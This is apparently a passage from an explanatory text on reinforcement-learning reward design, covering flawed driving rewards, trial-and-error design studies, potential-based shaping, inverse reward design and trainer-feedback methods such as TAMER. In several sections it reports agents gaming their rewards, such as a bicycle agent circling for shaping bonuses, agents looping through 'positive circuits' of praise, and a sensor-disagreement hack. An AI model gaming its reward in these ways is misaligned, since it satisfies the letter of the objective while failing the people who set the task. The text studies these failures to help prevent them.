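$$R = \text{backroll} \times (1 + 0.3\,\text{height} + 0.1\,\text{effort} + 0.05\,\text{backslide})$$

Here backroll is the speed of backward rotation, effort is how hard the motors drive the joints, and backslide is the speed of backward travel. Backward rotation multiplies everything else, so hopping without it earns nothing. The formula has no term for landing. It may have worked without one because a robot has to land somehow before it can jump again.

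The robot did learn to backflip from a hand-written formula, but OpenAI judged the result "a lot less elegant" than a backflip trained from a person's comparisons between video clips. This is weak experimental evidence, because the method's own developers were judging only two animations. Still, people can see elegance in the animations, and the formula doesn't include it.

### The crash rates that driving rewards tolerate

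Knox and colleagues also examined rewards that other researchers had written for self-driving cars. They collected 19 papers from 2017 to 2020, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine learning venues. They studied ten in detail and usually had to write to the authors, because only one of the ten fully stated its reward, discount factor, ending conditions and step length.

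"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" applies eight sanity checks to reward functions for self-driving cars. The first four detect faults: rewards for how to drive that may change which policy is best, disagreement with what people plainly prefer, too much tolerance of risk, and loopholes that the agent learns to use. The other four detect warning signs: missing quantities, quantities counted twice, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the task.

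One check compares a trip in which the car stays parked with one in which it drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Nine of the ten reward functions were described in enough detail to calculate the returns, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

The check on risk adds a third outcome, a successful trip, and asks what probability p of success would make driving exactly as good as staying parked:

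$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1 - p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Suppose a successful 10-kilometre trip earns a reward of 10, a crash earns −40 and staying parked earns 0. Driving then breaks even with staying parked when the probability of success is 0.8, or four successful trips for every crash. If crashes happen halfway through a trip on average, that is one crash every 45 kilometres. A designer who thinks of −40 as a heavy penalty may be surprised that it permits such a high crash rate.

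Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States by multiplying the crash rate for that age group by 37. The strictest of the nine reward functions would still rate a car as acceptable if it crashed about 2,000 times as often as those drunk teenagers.

These numbers come from research papers, not commercial cars, and one of the nine tasks was a racing video game. A low crash penalty can also be deliberate, because an agent that crashes constantly at the start of training may learn from a large penalty that it should never move. A permanently low penalty solves this early problem but misstates what the designer wants. Knox and colleagues instead suggest keeping the proper penalty in the definition of the task, starting training with a smaller one, and raising it as the driving improves.

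All eight author teams that described how they designed their rewards had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent and watched it, then changed the weights or the terms and retrained until the agent drove well enough. Knox and colleagues warn that the resulting reward may suit only the algorithm, the training time and the situations that the designers happened to test.

### Experiments on trial and error

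*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tested that warning, though it shares three authors with the driving paper and so isn't fully independent of it. In its survey of 24 experienced practitioners, 92% said they had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. Language models can now use trial and error too, revising reward code after each round of training, as Bahrpeyma (2026) describes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

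The test task was a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. A reward function for this task consists of just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Booth and colleagues generated 5,196 such reward functions, trained ten agents on each using Q-learning with different settings, and ranked the reward functions by the true score that the agents achieved. The rankings were barely related across settings, so a reward function that worked well with one setting did not necessarily work well with another. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the order is the same and 0 when there is no relation, was 0.07 between discount factors (γ) of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between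 two learning rates. One reward function produced about 94,000 steps without hunger over the whole of training with γ = 0.8, but only about 12,600 with γ = 0.99.

Many of those functions came from generating every combination of a fixed list of values, so plenty are ones no expert would write. A second test compared four learning algorithms on 107 functions that people had written by hand. Five of the six correlations were between −0.08 and 0.13, and the sixth was 0.25. With so few functions, most of these correlations can't rule out a relation, but they give no sign of a strong one. For two of the four algorithms, the best of the 107 functions was the true score, which is 1 when the agent isn't hungry and 0 when it is.

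Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people to design a reward for the task in an hour-long session, and offered a bonus for the best agents. The participants could also choose the algorithm and its settings. They were experts only in a loose sense, since a thorough course on reinforcement learning was enough to qualify. Most were doctoral students, and seven were undergraduates.

| What the participants did | Share |
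|---|---|
| Tried at least two reward functions | 93% |
| Added rewards beyond the true score, although none of the algorithms needed them | 97% |
| Submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for some positions of the food and water | 53% |
| Passed over a reward that worked much better with some standard algorithm | 68% (15 of 22) |

The 68% figure covers people who tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct for at least the easiest layouts. Booth and colleagues tested those rewards with standard algorithms rather than each participant's own settings, so the figure reflects how badly the rewards carried over to other setups. It doesn't show that people chose badly for their own setups.

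The 53% figure is harder to dismiss because it concerns the best possible policy, not how fast an agent learns. Of the 30 rewards, 25 were correct when the food and water were close together, but only 14 were correct when they were in opposite corners.

The session recordings suggest a cause. Most participants (83%) set the four rewards by judging how good each situation was. One reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, so it got 1, and being both was worst, so it got −1. Being hungry but not thirsty got 0.3, and being thirsty but not hungry got −0.35. This ranking looks sensible, but with these rewards the best policy is to drink forever and never eat. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 on most steps. If it instead walks nine steps to the food, eats for about ten steps until it gets thirsty, and walks nine steps back, it collects roughly 2.7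 + 10 − 9 = 3.7 over 28 steps, or only 0.13 per step.

The participant scored each situation separately, while the agent maximises the total reward over time. Only 30% of participants mentioned how rewards add up. The task had just four numbers and one aim, so experts seem unlikely to make this mistake less often in tasks with dozens of terms, although Booth and colleagues studied only this task.

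### Paying for progress

Almost all of those participants added *shaping*, which is extra reward that guides learning towards the task objective. Shaping can help in harder tasks because a *sparse* reward, such as 5 for reaching square 14 and 0 for everything else, gives the agent nothing to learn from until it first reaches that square. A *dense* reward gives it feedback along the way. This preference has lasted. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), 10 of 11 people who tuned a reward for a simulated lunar lander chose a dense one.

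The obvious form of shaping is to pay the agent for each step towards the goal. In the fifteen-square corridor, suppose the robot gets a bonus of 1 for every move to the right, on top of the prizes, with γ = 0.99. Walking from square 3 to square 14 earns eleven bonuses and the prize, for a return of about 15. If the robot instead paces between squares 3 and 4, it collects a bonus on every other move for as long as it likes:

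$$1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1 - \gamma^2} \approx 50.3$$

So the robot does better by never reaching the prize.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning reward on the half of each circle where it was heading towards the goal. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar problem in robot football, where rewards for getting to the ball can add up to more than the reward for scoring.

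Shaping can also do harm without creating a loop. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 driving papers they reviewed used shaping, for example by rewarding cars for staying near the centre of the lane or penalising lane changes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room. They studied eight of those 13 papers in detail, and none specified which part of the reward was the true objective and which was only guidance.

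### A bonus that cancels

A natural fix for the bicycle example is to penalize the agent for moving away from the goal by as much as it is rewarded for moving towards it. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) gives the exact form these rewards and penalties should take when rewards are discounted.

The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which can be a rough guess at how promising the state is. For a move from s to s′, the bonus is

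$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] + \cdots$$

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the next contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel. The same happens to +γ²Φ(s₂) and −γ²Φ(s₂), and to every later pair. After n moves, only two terms are left:

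$$\gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the run ends in a state with a potential of zero, the first of these terms is zero. If the run never ends and the potentials are bounded, the term shrinks towards zero because γⁿ does. Either way, the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀). This total depends only on where the agent started, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the best.

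The same reasoning applies from any state onwards. The bonus changes each Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The values of all actions in a state shift by the same amount, so the ranking of the actions doesn't change.

To try this in the corridor, let the potential of squares 1 to 13 be the number of the square, and let both prize squares have a potential of zero. From square 3 with γ = 0.9, the returns are:

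| Plan | Return without the bonus | Return with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Go left to the small prize | 0.81 | −2.19 |
| Go right to the large prize | 1.74 | −1.26 |
| Pace between squares 3 and 4 for ever | 0 | −3.00 |

Every plan loses exactly 3. Individual moves can have a positive bonus, such as 0.6 for stepping from square 3 to square 4, but stepping back loses 1.3.

Setting the potential to zero at the prize squares keeps the bonus from changing which direction is better. If square 14 had a potential of 14 instead, going right would gain an extra 14γ¹¹ and going left would not. At γ = 0.8, going left is better without the bonus, but this extra amount would raise the return for going right from 0.54 to 1.74 (before both plans lose the same 3) and make going right better.

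Ng and colleagues also proved that if the designer knows nothing about the transitions or the task reward, only bonuses of this form are guaranteed to preserve the best policy. Other bonuses may be harmless in a particular environment, but the designer needs to know something about that environment to be sure.

The theorem does not guarantee faster learning. Klassen points out in lecture slides that an ideal potential would be the optimal value function, but a designer who had that would have solved the task already. Ng and colleagues suggest rougher guesses based on the distance to the goal or on subgoals reached. Bahrpeyma reports that, for a learner that keeps a table of Q values and chooses actions by the usual rules, using the bonus is equivalent to starting the table at Φ(s) instead of zero. With neural networks, even adding a constant to every potential can change how well the agent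 learns, although it does not change which policy is best.

Shaping that follows the theorem also preserves any mistakes in the designer's original task reward. If that reward scores a crash higher than staying parked, the shaped reward will too. The theorem applies only when there is a separate task reward to preserve, and the driving papers did not identify one.

### Treating the formula as evidence

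Another approach accepts that the written reward will be wrong somewhere and changes how the agent uses it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a reward function as evidence about what the designer wants, not as the definition of it. How the agent should interpret that evidence depends on the situations the designer had in mind.

In one example, Alice builds a robot that should reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps with dirt and grass and writes a reward that works well there. Then the robot encounters lava, which she hadn't considered. Her reward contains no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows it literally may drive straight into it.

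*Inverse reward design* is the problem of working back from Alice's formula to what she probably meant. Let w̃ be the weights she wrote, w a possible set of true weights, and M̃ the environment she designed for. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she is likely to write weights that lead to good behaviour in that environment:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\text{true return, under } w, \text{ of the behaviour that } \tilde{w} \text{ produces in } \tilde{M}]\big)$$

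The number β stands for how good a designer she is. At β = 0 her formula reveals nothing, and the higher β is, the more closely the robot ties her true aims to how her formula performs in M̃. Bayes' rule then turns this around to give a probability for each possible w:

$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto P(\tilde{w} \mid w, \tilde{M})\,P(w)$$

Suppose the true weight on lava could be −10, 0 or +1, and the robot starts out thinking these equally likely. Alice's maps had no lava, so her formula produces the same behaviour and the same true return on them whichever weight is correct. The three weights therefore remain equally likely, even if she wrote 0 for lava. But a large true reward for walking on grass becomes unlikely, because her formula made the robot avoid grass on maps that had plenty of it.

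Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot handle this uncertainty by planning for the worst of the likely weights. Averaging over them would have made it act as if the average weight were the true one. The worst weight here is −10, so the robot goes round the lava unless the detour would greatly reduce its reward. In their simulated maps, such robots entered lava much less often than robots that optimized the reward as written. The method also helped with a form of reward hacking in which two sensors agreed during design but later disagreed on some squares. The robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

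A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would also avoid good surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold. The method worked less well when the reward relied on a terrain classifier that could label only dirt, grass and targets. The robot then had to find weights on its raw sensor readings that would explain behaviour planned from the classifier's labels, but those labels are not a simple weighted sum of the readings. The method also can't infer what Alice cares about unless its list of possible rewards includes something close to the true one.

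Booth and colleagues' results support the assumption that people write a reward with particular cases in mind. Many of their participants' rewards were correct for some positions of the food and water and wrong for others. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) uses this tendency by letting designers write a separate reward for each environment, instead of one that has to work in all of them. The method then infers a single set of true aims from the separate rewards.

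In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) have the robot search for environments where the current reward formula is most likely to fail. The designer sees how the robot would behave there and revises the formula before it is deployed. In a simplified driving task, this improved the car's behaviour in new environments faster than the alternatives they tested. The designer can spot a mistake just by looking at what the car did, but still has to turn each correction into a formula.

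## How does an agent learn from a trainer's praise and criticism?

A trainer can correct an agent without writing a formula, by watching it and pressing one key when it does well and another when it does badly. The agent learns from the key presses.

Knox and Stone (2009) define the problem formally in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. The agent acts in an MDP\R, an MDP without its reward function. Occasionally the trainer sends a positive or negative number, h, which reflects their opinion of what the agent has just done. The agent has to find the best policy it can from the states, the actions and these numbers. For experiments, Knox and Stone add a measure of performance, such as lines cleared in Tetris. The trainer knows this measure, but the agent never receives it. They call the problem "shaping" in the animal trainer's sense of rewarding closer and closer approximations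 to a behaviour, not in the sense of adding a bonus to a task reward.

### Reasons to use a trainer

A trainer doesn't need to know how to program, how the agent learns, or how to do the task themselves. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares the trainer to a sports coach, whose comments help athletes who perform far better than the coach could. Knox and Stone give the example of a simulated helicopter, which only an expert can fly, though many people can judge how well it is flying. Advice is also harder to give than praise or criticism, because a person may see that a move was bad without knowing why.

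Human feedback can also reduce the number of trials an agent needs. A self-driving car shouldn't have to hit barriers to learn to avoid them, and a person can criticize it as soon as it starts to drift.

These arguments depend on the trainer being able to see what matters soon after it happens. Knox and Stone acknowledge that some behaviour is hidden or has delayed results. In their 2008 paper, they relied on intuition rather than an experiment for the claim that judging takes less mental effort than performing.

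In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues put a software agent into LambdaMOO, a text-based online community, where it introduced people to each other, suggested topics and started word games. Over five months in 2000, 254 users sent it 3,171 rewards and punishments. It learned the preferences of users who had clear ones, although its average reward fell, partly because satisfied users stopped sending rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) found that people training a simulated robot used rewards to guide its future actions as well as to judge its past ones. When Thomaz and Breazeal changed the robot to accept guidance, it learned better on several measures.

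Both systems fed people's signals into ordinary reinforcement learning. Knox and Stone's method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), instead learns to predict the trainer's signal and uses that prediction to choose actions.

### One key press in TAMER

In Knox and Stone's experiments, the trainer pressed "p" for positive feedback and "n" for negative. In Tetris, pressing a key several times made the signal stronger. If the trainer pressed nothing, the agent didn't update its predictions, because silence could mean that the trainer was distracted or had left satisfied.

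A trainer's feedback arrives late because people take time to react. If the agent acts less than once a second, as in Tetris, the trainer can judge each action before the next one. If it acts several times a second, TAMER spreads the credit for the feedback over recent actions. It assumes a distribution of reaction times in which nobody responds in under 0.2 seconds. Each action's credit is the probability that the trainer was responding to it, so the credits add up to 1.

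Suppose the robot in the corridor moves every 0.2 seconds, and the trainer presses "p" halfway through a move. If all reaction times between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds are equally likely, the credits are:

| Time before the press | Move | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 seconds | right | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 seconds | right | 0.25 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 seconds | right | 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 seconds | left | 0.25 |

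The agent describes each action in its state by a list of numbers called features, **f**. A simple version has two features, which are (1, 0) for a move right and (0, 1) for a move left. TAMER averages the features of the recent moves, weighted by the credits c:

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_t c_t\,\mathbf{f}_t = (0.75,\ 0.25)$$

Its prediction of the trainer's signal is **w** · **x**, which means that it multiplies each number in **x** by a learned weight and adds up the results. It then changes the weights to reduce the error:

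$$\mathbf{w} \leftarrow \mathbf{w} + \alpha\,(h - \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{x}$$

Here α is the step size, which sets how far one press can move the weights. If the weights start at zero, the prediction is 0. With h = 1, the error is 1, and with α = 0.2 the new weights are 0.2 × 1 × (0.75, 0.25), or (0.15, 0.05). The 0.05 is credit for the move left, which the trainer may not have meant to praise.

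The robot compares the predicted signals for its next move, 0.15 for right and 0.05 for left, and goes right. If the trainer presses "p" again after the robot has made only right moves, **x** is (1, 0), the prediction is 0.15 and the error is 0.85. The weight for right rises by 0.17 to 0.32. That is still far below 1, but the agent only needs to rank the actions correctly, not predict the exact strength of the trainer's approval.

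With these two features, the robot now goes right from every square. A trainer who wanted it to go left on squares 1 to 3 couldn't teach that unless the features also identified the square. A trainer using TAMER can therefore avoid writing a reward, but someone still has to choose features that can express the behaviour.

The weights form a reward model, which learns from human judgements to predict how a person would score behaviour. The agent always takes the action with the highest predicted score. Knox and Stone found that the agent still explored enough in their tasks, because repeated criticism lowers a bad action's predicted score until another action has a higher one. This approach can fail if the best action is one the trainer doesn't know about.

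TAMER's code is close to that of ordinary reinforcement learning. Knox and Stone published steps for converting Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning, into TAMER. The main ones are to replace the reward with h, set γ to 0, always take the highest-scoring action and skip the update when h is 0. Setting γ to 0 makes the agent disregard future signals, on the assumption that the trainer has already considered the consequences of each action.

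The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts TAMER among the first methods that resemble modern RLHF, which developers use to train language models.

### Tetris

In Tetris, four-block pieces fall onto a board ten squares wide, and any full row disappears. Knox and Stone's agent chose where each piece would land. Its features were the changes a placement would make to 22 measurements of the board, such as column heights and the number of covered holes.

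Nine people trained agents. Five knew AI well and four had no computer science background. After practising, each spent about 15 minutes on the real session. By the third game, their agents cleared an average of about 66 lines. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for learners that used a programmed reward:

| Learner | Lines in game 3 | Best average | Games needed for the best average |
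|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 66 | 66 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy search | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

TAMER learned much faster, but the genetic algorithm eventually cleared almost 9,000 times as many lines. The genetic algorithm improved its weights by playing many games and keeping the weights that scored well, and it made no visible progress in its first 500 games.

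Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think their agents could get any better. Knox and Stone suspected that the small, fixed-size updates limited the agents' performance. The 22 measurements were probably not the cause, since some learners with much higher scores used the same kind of linear formula. Knox and Stone also suggested that a linear formula might be able to describe a good policy even if it couldn't predict a trainer's signals accurately.

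The comparison slightly overstates how quickly TAMER learns, because the three games don't include the trainers' own practice. The measurements of the board also came from earlier research on Tetris, so even the trainers with no technical background had help from experts. Still, the other learners in the table had similar help and needed many more games.

### Mountain car

In the mountain car task, a car starts between two steep hills and has to rock back and forth to build enough momentum to reach the top of one. The programmed reward is −1 per step, so a faster trip has a higher return. The car acts about every 150 milliseconds, which is too fast for a trainer to judge each action. As in the corridor example, TAMER therefore spread the credit for each press over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds before it.

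Nineteen people each trained three agents for 20 episodes per agent, and Knox and Stone counted only each person's last two agents. They compared these agents with two versions of Sarsa(λ), which used the same kind of features but learned from the programmed reward. They tuned one version's settings for the highest total reward after 3 episodes and the other's for the highest total after 20.

On average, the TAMER agents beat the 3-episode version throughout and the 20-episode version for the first five episodes, then performed about as well as the 20-episode version. The best five trainers' agents stayed ahead of both versions, while the worst five trainers' agents did somewhat worse than the 20-episode version. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

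The episode counts omit at least 50 rounds of tuning for Sarsa and each trainer's practice run for TAMER. AI researchers were also instructed to drive the car themselves until they knew a near-optimal strategy. The experiment therefore shows that people can pass on a skill quickly by pressing two keys, but it doesn't test whether they can teach a skill they lack. Knox and Stone concluded that human-trained agents perform well sooner, while well-tuned agents with a programmed reward reach a higher peak performance after many more trials.

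### Learning from images

TAMER's linear formula works when an expert has already reduced the state to a few useful features. It is poorly suited to a camera image or a game screen, where a single pixel is almost no help in judging whether an action is good. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the formula with a neural network and tested it on the Atari game Bowling. The player positions a character, releases the ball and can make it spin once on its way to the pins.

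The state was the last two game screens, or 51,200 pixel values. A network with that many inputs would normally need far more feedback than one person can give, so Warnell and colleagues split the learning into two parts. Before the trainer gave any feedback, they trained an autoencoder on screens from random play. An autoencoder is a pair of networks in which one compresses an image and the other tries to rebuild it. The compressing network learned to describe the screens in 100 numbers. They then froze its weights, so only a small network that took those numbers as input had to learn from the trainer.

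Deep TAMER also uses each key press more than once. It treats a press as a possible judgement of everything that happened between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier, which is about 76 screens at the game's speed. It stores every press with the actions the trainer might have been judging, and keeps retraining on samples of these records. Trainers pressed a key about once every 25 steps, while the agent learned from stored presses every 10 steps. A 15-minute session produced about 1,000 presses.

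Nine people trained agents for 15 minutes each, after 10 minutes of practice. On average, the agents passed their trainers' scores after 7 minutes, and by the end they had passed the score of a professional game tester. Six of the nine trainers produced an agent that played better than they did. Another five people used the original TAMER on the same screens, and their agents learned nothing useful. Two leading deep reinforcement learning methods of the time, Double DQN and A3C, also failed to learn anything useful in 15 minutes. In published results, several such methods had scored only 35 to 70 out of a possible 270 after days of training.

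These results support the coach analogy, although the trainers had played only two games each, so their scores were easy to beat. Warnell and colleagues changed the network, the pre-training and the reuse of presses together, so the comparison with TAMER doesn't show how much each change helped.

A later experiment suggests that the game's delayed score was a large part of why learners without a trainer struggled. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) used a modified version of Bowling in which the agent made one decision per roll and immediately received the number of pins it had knocked down as its score. Plain reinforcement learning then did about as well as an improved version of Deep TAMER.

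### Adding a trainer to a programmed reward

Trainers help most at the start and programmed rewards help most in the long run, so it makes sense to use both. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) describes human feedback as rich in information "yet flawed" and the programmed reward as "poor yet flawless". A trainer can judge a single move in the middle of a chess game, while the usual reward is zero until the game ends. But the trainer can get bored or make mistakes. The programmed reward is flawless only by definition, because it determines which policy counts as best, so the term also covers the driving rewards that scored a crash above staying parked.

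Knox and Stone tested eight ways to combine them on mountain car. They took the reward models of two earlier trainers, one typical and one the best of the nineteen, and used them to help Sarsa(λ) over 500 episodes. The most effective method left the reward alone and changed only how the agent picked its actions:

$$a = \arg\max_a \big[\,Q(s,a) + \beta\,\hat{H}(s,a)\,\big]$$

Ĥ(s, a) is the signal predicted from the trainer, and β is a weight that shrinks by 2% after every episode. The agent takes the action with the highest total.

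Suppose the robot in the corridor has found only the small prize. Its estimates on square 3 are 0.81 for left and 0 for right, so without the trainer's feedback it would keep going left. If the reward model predicts −1 for left and +1 for right, and β is 1, the totals are −0.19 and 1. The robot goes right, where it can find the large prize and learn the higher value from the programmed reward. After 100 episodes β has fallen to 0.13, so a trainer's mistake would have little influence.

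With suitable starting values for Q, this method earned the most reward over the 500 episodes with both trainers' models, and it essentially tied for the best final performance. Most of the combinations that beat Sarsa(λ) at the end of 500 episodes also beat Sarsa(λ) trained for 1,000 episodes. The starting values mattered because every return in mountain car is negative. If they are all zero, any action the agent tries soon looks worse than the ones it hasn't tried, so the actions the trainer favors look worse once the agent tries them. Starting the values at about −120 avoided this.

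Knox and Stone also used the reward model to define the potential for a bonus that cancels over a run. This had the least effect of the eight methods. They suggest that the trainers' signals showed which action was better in a given state but gave little information about which states were better. However, the trainers may have adapted to TAMER, which does not use the second kind of information.

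Advise, a method from 2013, treats the trainer's signals as votes on which action is right. Zhang and colleagues give its formula in their survey. If C is the probability that any one vote is correct, and Δ is the number of votes for an action minus the number against it, the probability that the action is good is

$$P_c(a) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

The agent multiplies P_c, the probability that an action is correct given the trainer's feedback, by the probability of choosing that action based on its own learning. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a robot's experience gives left a probability of 0.7 and right 0.3, and the trainer is correct 80% of the time (C = 0.8). If the trainer has approved of right twice and disapproved of left once, P_c is 0.94 for right and 0.2 for left. The probability of going right then rises from 0.3 to about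 0.67. With C = 0.5, the feedback is random and doesn't change the robot's policy. Bahrpeyma classifies methods like this as guidance used alongside the reward, whereas TAMER replaces the reward.

GUIDE adds the trainer's score to the programmed reward. The trainer moves a mouse up or down a scale to give a continuous score between −1 and 1, and the system shifts each score back by one or two seconds to allow for reaction time. A second network learns to imitate the trainer's scoring and takes over after ten minutes. Zhang, Ji and colleagues tested GUIDE with 50 people who had no training in the method, far more than in most earlier studies. In two maze games, where the agent had to find a treasure or catch an opponent, its success rate was up to 30 percentage points higher than that of the same learner without a trainer. But the trainer's scores need not cancel out over a run, so adding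 them could change which policy is best.

The benchmark was still an expert's hand-written reward for exploring the maze and approaching the target. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) used the scores that the same 50 people had already given to train agents that did better in both mazes than agents trained with the expert's reward. They found that trainers often scored similar behaviour very differently at different times, so they compared only scores given within about five seconds of each other. They then learned a separate reward model for each person and used a vote across the 50 models to decide which behaviour was better. The expert's reward used only distances and the area explored, so a more careful expert might have written a better one.

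## Why does it fail to treat praise as ordinary reward?

TAMER picks the action with the highest predicted signal from the trainer and ignores everything after it. If an agent instead treats the trainer's signals as the reward R in the Markov decision process and maximises their discounted sum, as it would with a programmed reward, it often never reaches the goal on tasks that end at one.

Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), called this the *positive circuits* problem. A positive circuit is a series of moves that returns the agent to where it began and earns more praise than criticism along the way. If the agent gives enough weight to future reward, it earns more by repeating the circuit than by reaching the goal, where the praise stops. The hand-written reward that led the bicycle to ride in circles had the same problem.

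### Trainers praise more than they criticise

In Thomaz and Breazeal's experiment, 18 people taught a simulated robot to bake a cake by sending it positive and negative messages. On average, 69.8% of a person's messages were positive. The robot's progress doesn't explain this, because 16 of the 18 people already sent more positive than negative messages in the first quarter of training, when the robot was usually at its worst.

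Knox and Stone found an even stronger bias when they added up the signals from two earlier studies, in which 27 people had taught Tetris and 19 had taught mountain car. Of these 46 trainers, 45 gave more praise than criticism, and one gave equal amounts of both. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game gave more praise than criticism.

Thomaz and Breazeal suggest that people were trying to encourage the robot, and some participants said they thought it would learn better from positive feedback. Criticism may also have seemed pointless, since the robot didn't visibly react to it. The bias is still a practical concern for people who build TAMER agents, and *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) describes an attempt to make the algorithm more robust to it.

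### When circling pays more than finishing

Suppose a trainer's signals average 0.5 a step, both on the way to the goal and around some loop. Reaching the goal takes nineteen praised steps, followed by a reward of 10. The returns are:

| γ | Circling for ever | Finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 5.7 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 17 |

The agent should finish at γ = 0.9 and circle at γ = 0.99, although the trainer's signals are the same in both cases. The difference between the two returns shows where the choice reverses:

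$$G_{\text{finish}} - G_{\text{circle}} = \gamma^{19}\left(10 - \frac{0.5}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

Both plans earn the same amount for the first nineteen steps. After that, finishing earns 10 and nothing more, while circling earns 0.5 a step forever, which is worth 0.5/(1 − γ) at that point. Finishing is therefore better only when γ is below 0.95, however long the route is. At γ = 0.99, the reward at the goal would have to be more than 50, or more than fifty key presses if each counts as 1. At γ = 1, no finite reward would be enough.

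The trainer could instead criticise the agent enough that no loop gives it a positive total reward. Knox and Stone doubted that people would find this natural, and tested what happens when people train agents with different discount factors.

### Two experiments with the discount factor

The first experiment used the reward models learned from the 19 people who had trained mountain car agents with TAMER. Knox and Stone kept each model fixed and used it as the reward function for a version of Sarsa(λ), at fifteen discount factors from 0 to 1. The agents trained for 4,000 episodes, each of which stopped after 400 steps if the car hadn't reached the top of the hill.

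All 19 models led to the worst possible final result at γ = 1, and 18 did at γ = 0.99. Yet every model predicted more praise per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. The agents at γ = 1 drove well early in training, then quickly got worse. Knox and Stone watched five of them, and each kept driving round roughly the same circuit.

These agents were good at maximising their reward but did poorly at the task, which was to reach the top quickly. Better learning algorithms would not have helped, because the behaviour that earned the most predicted praise was not the behaviour the trainers wanted.

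However, the trainers had given their signals to TAMER agents, which ignore future reward, and might have trained a far-sighted agent differently. In the second experiment, people therefore trained agents that already used the discount factor being tested.

Knox and Stone used an algorithm that they named VI-TAMER in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013). It runs two processes side by side. TAMER turns the trainer's key presses into a reward model, Ĥ(s, a), while value iteration, a standard planning method, repeatedly updates the value of every state:

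$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \Big[\hat{H}(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

This is the Bellman optimality equation with the predicted signal in place of the reward. The agent knows the transition function T, so it doesn't have to learn where its moves lead. The task was a 30-square maze whose shortest route to the goal took 19 moves. VI-TAMER updated all 30 values about 40 times during each 0.8-second move, so a key press could change the agent's whole plan within a few moves. If the agent still failed, the likely cause was the objective, not slow learning.

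Forty-two people recruited online each trained one agent, with γ set to 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. They were told to teach a robot frog to find water as fast as possible. Training stopped when the agent had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps.

Agents did worse as γ rose. Each group had only seven to ten people, but significantly more agents reached the goal all five times at γ = 0 than at γ = 0.9 or γ = 1. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 was not significant.

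Some trainers seem to have adapted. At γ = 0.99 and γ = 1, most gave more criticism than praise, unlike the trainers in earlier studies. One trainer in the γ = 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key worked. In each group, the agents that never reached the goal were the ones whose trainers had given the most praise relative to criticism. This pattern would be hard to explain without positive circuits.

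Because the maze was small, Knox and Stone could check every reward model for positive circuits. They found at least one in 35 of the 42 models (83%), including about half of the models from trainers who had mostly criticised. A model has a positive circuit if even one loop has a positive total, so this can happen when the trainer's signals are negative overall.

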